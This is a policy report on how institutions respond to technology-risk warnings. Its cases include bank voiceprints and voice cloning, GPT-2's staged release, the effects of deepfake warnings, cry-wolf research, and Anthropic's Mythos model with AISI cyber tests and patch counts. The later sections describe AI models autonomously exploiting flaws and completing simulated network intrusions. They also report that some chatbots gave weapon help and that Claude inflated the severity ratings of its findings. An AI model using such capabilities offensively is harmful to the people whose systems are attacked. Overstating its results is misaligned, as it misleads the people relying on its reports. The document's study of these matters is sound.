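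In July 2025 Sam Altman raised the matter again at a Federal Reserve conference, saying that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints and that it was crazy for some institutions to still accept them. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top banking regulator, replied that this might be something to think about "partnering on", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive 'fraud crisis'* (2025), but she did not announce a rule or a date.

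There is no reliable public count of the banks and agencies that accept voiceprints in 2026, but some large ones do. The broker Charles Schwab still invites customers to say "my voice is my password", though riskier transactions may also need a PIN, according to its *Schwab voice ID Service*. Fidelity, another large investment company, offers to enrol customers when they call and describes voiceprints as very strong security. PLANADVISER, a trade publication on retirement savings, lists TIAA, Transamerica and Empower alongside Schwab and Fidelity as users of voice tools. HSBC's branches in the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man let customers replace their security number with a voiceprint, according to HSBC's *Voice ID*.

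The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) also enrols callers, according to its *Privacy notice* (2026). YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition* reports that the ATO had more than 7.1 million voiceprints in 2023 and Centrelink had 3.8 million. The head of the agency that runs Centrelink responded to the Guardian's test that year by calling voice recognition "highly secure".

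Companies still sell voice authentication. Amazon closed its service in May 2026, but it referred its customers to a specialist company, and a consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* blamed the closure on poor investment. Three months later, in *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026), Microsoft announced voice authentication for its call-centre software.

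In surveys, far more financial organisations express concern about deepfakes than report changing their procedures. In BioCatch's *2024 AI, Fraud, and Financial Crime Survey* (2024), 91% said they were rethinking voice verification for big customers. But BioCatch sells fraud detection, and an organisation can rethink verification without changing it. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports more useful figures from a spring 2025 poll of 125 executives. 20% had no formal plan and 47% were preparing. A third had changed their procedures, but they did so because they had already experienced deepfake attacks.

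### Why a bank might keep voiceprints

A bank may recognise the danger and still keep using voiceprints, because without them many callers would go back to answering questions about their date of birth or mother's maiden name, and criminals have stolen huge quantities of such data. HSBC UK (2021) claimed that its voice system had stopped £249 million of attempted fraud in a year. That was before good voice cloning was cheap, but it helps explain why the bank would be reluctant to give the system up.

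Suppose 1,000 fraudsters call a bank, and 300 of them can answer the security questions. The number who get in depends on how many of those 300 also have a convincing copy of the customer's voice.

| Check | Frauds that succeed if 5% have a copy | If 40% have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Voice alone | 50 | 400 |
| Questions alone | 300 | 300 |
| Both | 15 | 120 |

The bank is right to prefer voice recognition to security questions if a fraudster has a 5% chance of being able to imitate a customer's voice, but wrong if that chance rises to 40%, even though its own system hasn't changed. Requiring both checks is best either way, provided that fraudsters who have the answers are no more likely to have the voice. However, a criminal who has studied one rich customer may well have both.

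Banks mostly combine checks. Wells Fargo told KQED that a voiceprint alone would not open an account. The BBC reporter Shari Vahl got past the voice checks at Santander and Halifax with a copy of her own voice, but she was calling from her registered phone, which a thief would also have needed. Both banks told her that voice checks were still safer than security questions, and Santander said it had seen no fraud from them. But Vahl, in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, points out that a criminal who gets this far might learn about recent transactions and could use them to convince the customer that he works for the bank.

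In the best-known losses, criminals fooled people rather than voiceprint software. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) describes a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief financial officer. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the Italian bank Fideuram lost €95 million in October 2026 to criminals who used AI impersonation, but there is no sign that they got past a voiceprint check. Ending voice authentication would not have protected the finance worker, who needed a rule such as calling the officer back on a known number.

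OpenAI's advice was therefore sound but addressed only part of the problem, and banks had a cheaper, partial substitute for following it. Charles Schwab goes further, telling customers that deepfakes are "no match" for its technology. That is hard to accept without independent tests. Goldstein and Sattar, who work for a fraud-detection company and have no obvious reason to understate the technology's performance, write that systems which detect fake voices well in the laboratory often do worse on real phone lines.

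### Organisations that can do little with a warning

Goldstein and Sattar also observe that banks with small fraud teams take longer to evaluate and install new tools. In a 2026 survey by the software company DataVisor, 74% of fraud managers called AI-driven fraud a top threat and 67% said they lacked the infrastructure to defend against it, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushing pace on need for advanced deepfake detection tools*. DataVisor sells such infrastructure, but it surveyed people whose job is to stop fraud, and many organisations have nobody in that job.

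Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, have few security staff and put off basic precautions. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

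Companies that neglected security may have been making a reasonable gamble. Breaking into a company used to take skilled people many hours, there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals, and a small firm was seldom worth the trouble. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this protection by making attacks cheaper. They also expect most of these firms to spend more on security only after suffering a costly attack, as companies generally have in the past.

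The reasoning of a manager who considers only the firm's own money can be put simply. Let p be the chance of a serious attack in a year, L the firm's loss from one, r the share of that loss a defence would prevent, and C the yearly cost of the defence. The defence pays for itself when

p × r × L > C.

Suppose a clinic thinks it has a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $300,000. A defence that would prevent 80% of the loss costs $15,000 a year. The expected saving is $4,800 a year, so the clinic does not buy the defence. Its manager then reads a warning about AI, believes it, and triples her estimate of the risk to 6%. The expected saving rises to $14,400, which is still less than the defence costs, so the clinic still does not buy it.

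A warning changes only p, but government can change the other terms. A grant or free tool that reduced the cost to $4,000 would have persuaded her even before the warning. A law that made the clinic pay for the harm to its patients would have done the same if that harm came to another million dollars, because the expected saving would then be $20,800. But such a law could also bankrupt a clinic that couldn't afford the defence.

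Warnings can fail when the people who give them cannot make anyone act, as happened with WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in May 2017. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and NHS Digital, which ran information technology for England's health service, sent hospitals alerts in March and April telling them to install it. Before the attack, NHS Digital had also inspected security at 88 of the 236 NHS trusts. None passed, but it could not order them to improve. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The government then provided tens of millions of pounds for security, much as Murphy and Stone would predict.

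### Which features predict action

| | Y2K | Quantum computing | Pandemics | Synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Fixed by the calendar | Targets that organisations set themselves | None | None |
| Remedy | Known from the start | Standards only from 2024 | Some equipment, but no vaccine for an unknown germ | Other checks, each with weaknesses |
| Responsible owner | Each organisation, with others checking | Clear for browsers, absent for Bitcoin | Divided among agencies and levels of government | Each bank or agency |
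| Who pays | Mostly those who would suffer the failures | Owners, for a benefit that may be years away | Taxpayers, for a benefit that may never be visible | Institutions, while customers may share the losses |
| Response | Large organisations repaired most important systems in time | Fast in browsers, slow elsewhere | Some vaccines and plans, too few masks | Extra checks, continued use of voiceprints |

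Y2K had all four features in its favour and drew by far the strongest response, so comparing the cases cannot show which feature produced that response. Comparing responses within a case is more informative. For Y2K, the remedy and the owners of old programs stayed much the same from 1971 to 1998, but the owners acted only when the date was near. In quantum computing, everyone faces the same uncertainty about dates, and the systems that changed first were those that a handful of companies could change for all their users. These comparisons suggest that the best predictors of action are a near date that nobody can postpone and an owner who can apply the remedy centrally. A known remedy seems necessary but is not enough, since banks could have stopped accepting voiceprints at any time.

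Recent harm may matter as much as any of the four factors. It came before South Korea's testing reforms, the American purchase of smallpox vaccine, the NHS's new security money and many of the banks' changes. That is discouraging for anyone who issues a warning, because warnings are meant to prompt action before the harm.

These four cases don't establish a general rule. Even if each feature were simply present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and four cases could cover at most four. The cases were also chosen because they are famous, and a warning that people heeded promptly and with little trouble may be less likely to become famous.

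## What false and overstated warnings cost

An organisation that acts on a false or overstated warning wastes money and staff time. People may also stop believing whoever gave the warning, or become suspicious of everything, including things that are true. The person who gave it may profit from it, which gives them a reason to exaggerate again. The harm can range from almost nothing to helping start a war.

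### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019, OpenAI released only the smallest of the four versions of its text generator GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and fill social media with abuse. OpenAI released the next two versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, it gave outside researchers access and monitored forums known for disinformation and hate.

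Others soon built similar models despite the decision to withhold the original. In August two students from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published one, partly to show that they could. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made his own version but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers.

OpenAI found no direct misuse of GPT-2 on public forums, but it did find people discussing misuse, and it thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted these discussions. This is one of the few direct observations of attention hazard, and the effect was small. The discussions had declined by May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though the company admitted it could not be aware of every threat.

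Some researchers thought OpenAI had overreacted. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. On that view, a fairly harmless model was ideal for practicing how to handle more dangerous ones.

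Later events partly support both sides. The misuse OpenAI had warned about did occur, but later than the company had expected and with better models. In 2024 OpenAI reported that propagandists linked to Russia, China and Iran had used its tools to write posts and comments, apparently without reaching many real people. As for the rehearsal, Etzioni's own institute released a language model in stages, and OpenAI handled Astra in a similar way seven years later. But Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2 in 2023, so the practice survived mainly at companies that also had commercial reasons to keep their models private.

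If delaying GPT-2's release was a mistake, it did little harm to researchers, who waited nine months for a model that some of them could rebuild. The greater harm may be that sceptics can now cite GPT-2 whenever a developer calls a model dangerous.

### Terrorists and weapons of mass destruction

A false warning does far more harm when a government goes to war over it. In CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center, the terrorism researcher Peter Bergen described how fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction spread in Washington after September 11. Within weeks, letters containing anthrax and Islamist slogans arrived. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher working for the American government, had sent them. The CIA learned that bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who sketched a bomb for him. Vice President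 Dick Cheney began travelling with a biohazard suit.

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq in the false belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. According to Bergen, the invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The war also brought some of Saddam's officials together with members of al-Qaeda, which then set off crude chlorine bombs.

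Fear of terrorism was one of several causes of the Iraq war. Senior officials had wanted to attack Iraq immediately after September 11, and defectors had lied about its weapons. But the fear made a doubtful claim about those weapons seem too dangerous to ignore. More trust in warnings would have hurt the administration in 2003, but it would have helped in the spring and summer of 2001, when the administration discounted accurate CIA warnings about al-Qaeda.

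Actual attempts have had poor results. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its nerve gas killed 13 people in the crowded Tokyo subway. The Islamic State, which at its height ruled more people than live in New York City, produced only chlorine devices and weak mustard gas. A gunman in Orlando with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins, a leading specialist. Prevention may explain some of this, since American forces hunted down the chlorine bombers, but Aum and the Islamic State had years to improve their weapons.

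Bergen nonetheless takes current warnings about AI seriously. He thinks terrorists failed because the work was too difficult, and AI may make it easier. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them dangerous to people. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction and found that a third gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack. Former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, told a Cambridge researcher that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Bergen concedes that terrorists usually prefer simple, reliable methods, and that making new viruses still takes specialized laboratories.

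He also finds the alarm more believable because it comes from AI executives instead of politicians. This is his weakest reason, since executives may benefit when their products seem powerful, and the alarm over GPT-2 also came from a developer. The tests are better evidence because outsiders can repeat them, although a useful answer from a chatbot is still far from a working weapon.

### Warning people about deepfakes

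Accurate warnings can also make people worse at judging what is true. A deepfake is a realistic but fabricated video, recording or photograph of someone. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) showed 1,396 Americans a video of an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Half of each group also read a warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

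Everyone then used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video, so people became more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. A second experiment used a real 2002 clip in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, the warning raised the share who called the clip fake from 24% to 35%. It also made them 14 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that he had once supported access to abortion.

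When most videos are genuine, this kind of suspicion mostly leads people to reject genuine ones. Suppose someone sees 1,000 political videos, of which ten are fake, and a warning makes him ten percentage points more likely to reject any of them. He will reject one more fake video and 99 more genuine ones. The warning helps him only if believing a fake video is about a hundred times worse than rejecting a genuine one.

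The experiments may exaggerate the problem, because participants read the warning just before watching and nobody measured how long their suspicion lasted. Newer results are mixed. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed 275 Americans either a deepfake or a real video in which a fictional official seemed to admit taking a bribe. A general warning about deepfakes did not make viewers more likely to call the video fake, but it did make them less certain of his guilt. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average belief that he was guilty fell from 2.14 to 0.73 for the deepfake and from 2.18 to 1.49 for the real video. Viewers seem to have discounted the fake more, which is what a warning should achieve, but each group had only about 40 people.

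A warning's content also matters. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that brief tips about specific visual errors helped people recognise fake images without making them more doubtful of real ones. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun found that both written information and interactive games made people better at spotting political deepfakes. Such training will probably need frequent updates, because developers keep removing the errors it teaches people to look for.

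Misplaced suspicion harms honest publishers. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or an AI image, and many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. Believing that an image came from AI reduced demand for the outlet's newsletter by about ten percentage points, even when the image was a real photograph.

### The liar's dividend

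Suspicion also helps liars, who benefit when people doubt genuine evidence because they know that fakes exist. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a video of a real, embarrassing remark by a former politician. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as fake.

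After a written story, the lie raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). In one experiment, it reduced the share who opposed him from 44% to about 33%. After a video, it had no clear effect in three of four tests, even though deepfakes ought to have made the lie most plausible there. A plain denial of a written story also worked nearly as well as a claim of misinformation, so a politician may not need public fear of AI to get away with lying.

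Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) did find a large effect for video in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of an American state politician slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership more than a point higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology.

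But an apology for being drunk at work admits the offence, so part of that gap comes from the harm of confessing. The researchers estimated that only about a sixth of the effect came from people doubting the video. Neither team varied whether participants had been warned about deepfakes beforehand, so these experiments show that lying can help the liar, but not that warnings make it more effective. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff and her colleagues suggested that false claims might become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows. Their one positive result for video came in November 2022, when more people had heard of deepfakes than in their first test, but also just after an election, when party loyalties were strong.

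### The deepfake elections of 2024

Many people expected deepfakes to do great damage in 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries with national elections. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of respondents were concerned about people using AI to create fake content.

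Some of the feared incidents happened. In the same month, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But researchers found no good evidence that deepfakes changed the result of a major election. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections collected by the magazine *Wired*. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

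Preparation may have helped a little, since American regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited automated calls within weeks of the New Hampshire incident. However, research from before the 2024 warnings suggested that the forecasts were too high. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes 2020 experiments with 5,724 Americans, which found little evidence that deepfakes were uniquely able to fool voters.

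The forecasts may also have been early. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, reading out his own old social media posts. A tiny label in the corner identified it as AI-generated. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who recognised them as fake, so labels may not be enough to prevent the harm.

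### A warning that paid

The financial gain from a warning is usually hard to measure, but *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Campante, Durante and colleagues, measured it at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Some readers took a quiz on telling real photographs from AI images. The quiz increased their concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and reduced their trust in news, including the newspaper, by 0.1. Yet their daily visits to its site rose by 2.5%. Five months later the paper had kept 1.1% more of these subscribers, or about a third fewer cancellations. About 6,000 participants had let the researchers track their browsing and subscriptions, according to Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers.

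The researchers' explanation is that a reliable source becomes more valuable when trust in news falls. But the newspaper kept the extra subscribers, while other publishers shared the loss of trust. A business can therefore gain from a warning that leaves everyone else worse off, even if the warning is accurate.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

People may ignore a true warning after several false ones, which is called the cry-wolf effect. The best evidence on this comes from weather forecasters, because they issue thousands of warnings and can soon check each one. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

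In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described laboratory experiments in which he threatened volunteers with electric shocks and then cancelled the threat. The next threat frightened them less. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found signs of a similar effect outside the laboratory in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Expected tornado deaths were 12% to 29% higher in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

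Survey results are less consistent. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, but that their beliefs about the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. A rate that residents misjudged probably did not make them complacent, so the counties may have differed in some other way. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that the actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether they took shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter also found that false alarms mattered little to residents of the Carolinas who had received two hurricane evacuation orders in the summer of 1996.

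The wording of a warning may matter more than a few false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide whether to treat roads against ice. More false alarms made the volunteers only slightly less willing to follow the advice they were given, but telling them the probability of freezing led to noticeably better decisions.

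On this evidence, the cry-wolf effect is real but usually modest for weather warnings. One reason is that taking shelter takes so little effort that spending 20 minutes in a basement is worthwhile even if only a quarter of warnings are right. Replacing a hospital's computers may not be worthwhile at that accuracy.

False warnings about AI capabilities probably damage credibility more than other false warnings do. Preparing for the predicted misuse is often expensive, and years may pass before anyone can tell whether the warning was right. The companies that give these warnings also sell the technology, so listeners can easily attribute any mistake to commercial interest. People may also forget which company was wrong, so one company's exaggeration could make them doubt another's accurate warning.

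### When preparation makes a warning look false

Some warnings look false because people acted on them. If defenders repair a weakness in time, nothing happens, and sceptics may conclude that there was never any danger, as many did after Y2K. When defences are strong, the absence of harm is weaker evidence that a warning was false.

Suppose an observer thinks a warning of attacks is equally likely to be right or wrong. If it is right, an unprepared group of organisations has an 80% chance of suffering an attack within a year, and a prepared group has a 10% chance. If it is wrong, either group has a 2% chance. The table shows what the observer should believe after a year without an attack.

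| Group observed | Chance of a quiet year if the warning was right | Chance if it was wrong | Belief afterwards that it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| Unprepared | 20% | 98% | 17% |

When a predicted harm does not occur, preparation may have prevented it, but if people who did not prepare also escape it, that is strong evidence of a false alarm. This is why historians can be fairly sure that the American swine flu scare of 1976 was a false alarm. After a new flu virus killed a soldier in New Jersey, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no pandemic came. Vaccination cannot explain that, because most Americans never had the vaccine and the virus did not spread among them or in other countries. Doctors found several hundred cases of a paralysing illness, Guillain-Barré syndrome, among the vaccinated, and the government stopped the programme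 that December.

Sometimes scientists can show that a danger was real even though people avoided the worst of it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases. Scientists had already found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and they soon traced it to chlorine from these gases, so they could confirm the danger without waiting for the ozone to disappear elsewhere.

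Investigators could look for similar evidence after a warning about misuse. Independent testers can check whether the model has the capability. Defenders' records may show attacks that would have succeeded before the repairs, and researchers can leave decoy computers unrepaired and count the attempts against them. They can also compare organisations that prepared with similar ones that did not, unless both received the same automatic updates. This comparison is easier if the developer says in advance what it expects to happen to unprepared organisations, and by what date. Even these methods can miss a real danger, because attackers who find most targets protected may give up and leave the decoys alone.

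## What followed the AI developers' warnings of 2025 and 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to be released to the public. Instead, the company gave access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before anyone else had a model as capable.

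Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The public learned that the capability existed and roughly how strong it was, and maintainers learned of flaws in their own programs. Unlike most warnings, this one also gave a few defenders a tool for acting on it.

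Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, Mythos turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks 181 times, while the company's previous best model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, checked Anthropic's claim that it had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), he described finding a fix dated March 25 in code that was about 27 years old.

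### The critics

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* and complained that reporters were repeating the company's claims without questioning them. He also said that Aisle, a security company, had found the same flaws with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. If so, withholding Mythos kept less from attackers than Anthropic suggested. A commenter on his blog replied that small models often report flaws in sound code, and that Aisle had told these ones where to look, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program.

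Schneier wrote that everyone who was panicking was right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the date. He thought defenders had the advantage for now, because AI finds flaws more easily than it builds attacks, and a defender only has to find the flaw.

Later that week, Schneier and David Lie made a fuller case in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. Anthropic had said that outside reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but it had not said how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. They argued that without that figure, nobody could tell whether the published successes were typical. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them.

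Schneier and Lie also worried about software that nobody had chosen to protect. AI models do best with programs that resemble their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. They are probably worse at medical devices, industrial equipment and the software of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the expertise the model lacks, while the field's own specialists have no access to the model. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted funded access for academics and other experts, which would cover more software but also give thieves more places to steal the model from.

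Schneier and Lie objected mainly that a private company with limited staff was deciding which infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked a flaw in a hospital's software, the patients harmed would have had no say in that decision. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits and a legal duty to publish overall performance figures. They said they were not condemning Anthropic, which they thought seemed to be trying to act responsibly.

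By June, Schneier was less patient. He wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that the company was asking people to take its word. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, though one reader pointed out that he could not know this without the data he had complained about.

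Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, but he thought the caution was justified here. He cited people who had no stake in the launch. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, said AI-written reports of flaws had recently changed from obvious rubbish to real findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, said he was spending hours a day on reports, many of them very good. Their experience supports the claim that the danger was real, but the reports they described were made with models already available, so the change had begun before the warning.

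### Independent tests, and how soon a rival caught up

Governments wanted independent verification because Anthropic's statements alone could not settle the argument, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and had been testing AI models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved about seven in ten expert-level tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. It failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, though it got stuck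 on ordinary computers before reaching the equipment.

These results are evidence against the charge that the warning was only marketing, but they support a narrower claim than some headlines made. In the simulation, the attacker was already inside the network, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

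OpenAI caught up quickly by some measures. On April 30, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks and Mythos 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in two of ten attempts, and AISI later gave the figure as three.

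By then the AI Security Institute had also tested a newer version of Mythos. It reported that this version completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten. Epoch AI explained that people disagreed about which company was ahead because some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos, which was about as good, while the Glasswing partners were using a much stronger version.

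Ten attempts are too few to detect small differences. A model with a true success rate of 30% will complete one to five of ten attempts in about 92% of such tests, so scores of two and three are indistinguishable. A score of six is more likely to reflect a real improvement, and the first success at the industrial simulation also suggests one.

AISI thought Mythos was probably a result of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding rather than "a breakthrough specific to one model", according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*. If that is right, other companies would have reached the same capability even if Anthropic had said nothing. This weakens the case for silence, because attackers would soon have learned of the capability from somebody else. It also means Anthropic could not have gained much time by withholding its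 model.

Still, the buffer continued after GPT-5.5 appeared, because OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them, although some attackers will get around that. Attackers who wanted a model they could run unobserved had to wait for open-weight models, which AISI estimated were four to seven months behind. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

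### What defenders found and repaired

Anthropic has published figures on two efforts, one by partners examining their own software and one by Anthropic examining open-source projects. In its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual.

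No outsider has audited the total of 10,000, and flaws that have been found may still be unrepaired. Mozilla's result is the most useful of these because it is a count of repairs. A browser maker can also deliver repairs to most users within days, so this was close to the ideal case for an advance warning.

Progress on open-source software was much slower. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in this software. A message to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, included the dashboard's figures from May.

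| Anthropic's count for open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models identified | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived.

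Not all of these flaws need a patch. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, and it warned that some might be false. It may also have missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement. But in May it accepted that the low number of patches reflected "a genuine problem". Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

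Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already available to the public. According to Anthropic, open-source repairs were slower largely because they usually depend on volunteers. Donations of a few million dollars were small compared with the work that the reports created for these volunteers.

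### An independent count

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the project since it began. His figures come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list in which the company records findings before it reveals their details. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports his count from November, when the ledger had 7,349 entries. Of these, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Only 217 of the remaining 5,276 were marked as fixed.

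That is about 0.6% of the 37,966 possible flaws, but this figure understates the project's results because most of the candidates had not reached a maintainer who could patch them. The share fixed among flaws that had reached one was about 4% by Garrity's count and 12% by Anthropic's.

Both counts come from Anthropic, so they should agree better than they do. Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, which could explain part of the gap but not all of it. Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard already showed 421 patched flaws in early September, while the ledger showed 202. All 421 should have passed the 45-day mark by November, but the ledger had risen only to 217. Anthropic did not answer Poireault's request for comment.

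Garrity also found that the model overstated how serious its findings were. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The project's early headlines relied partly on the model's own ratings.

The dashboard now gives the kind of figure that Schneier and Lie had asked for. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. But they prioritized serious findings, so the sample may not be typical. The figure also counts real flaws that someone else had already reported. Stenberg's experience with cURL was less encouraging. He received 45 reports and had examined 34 by November 6. Of those, 19 were not security flaws and six were confirmed flaws of low severity.

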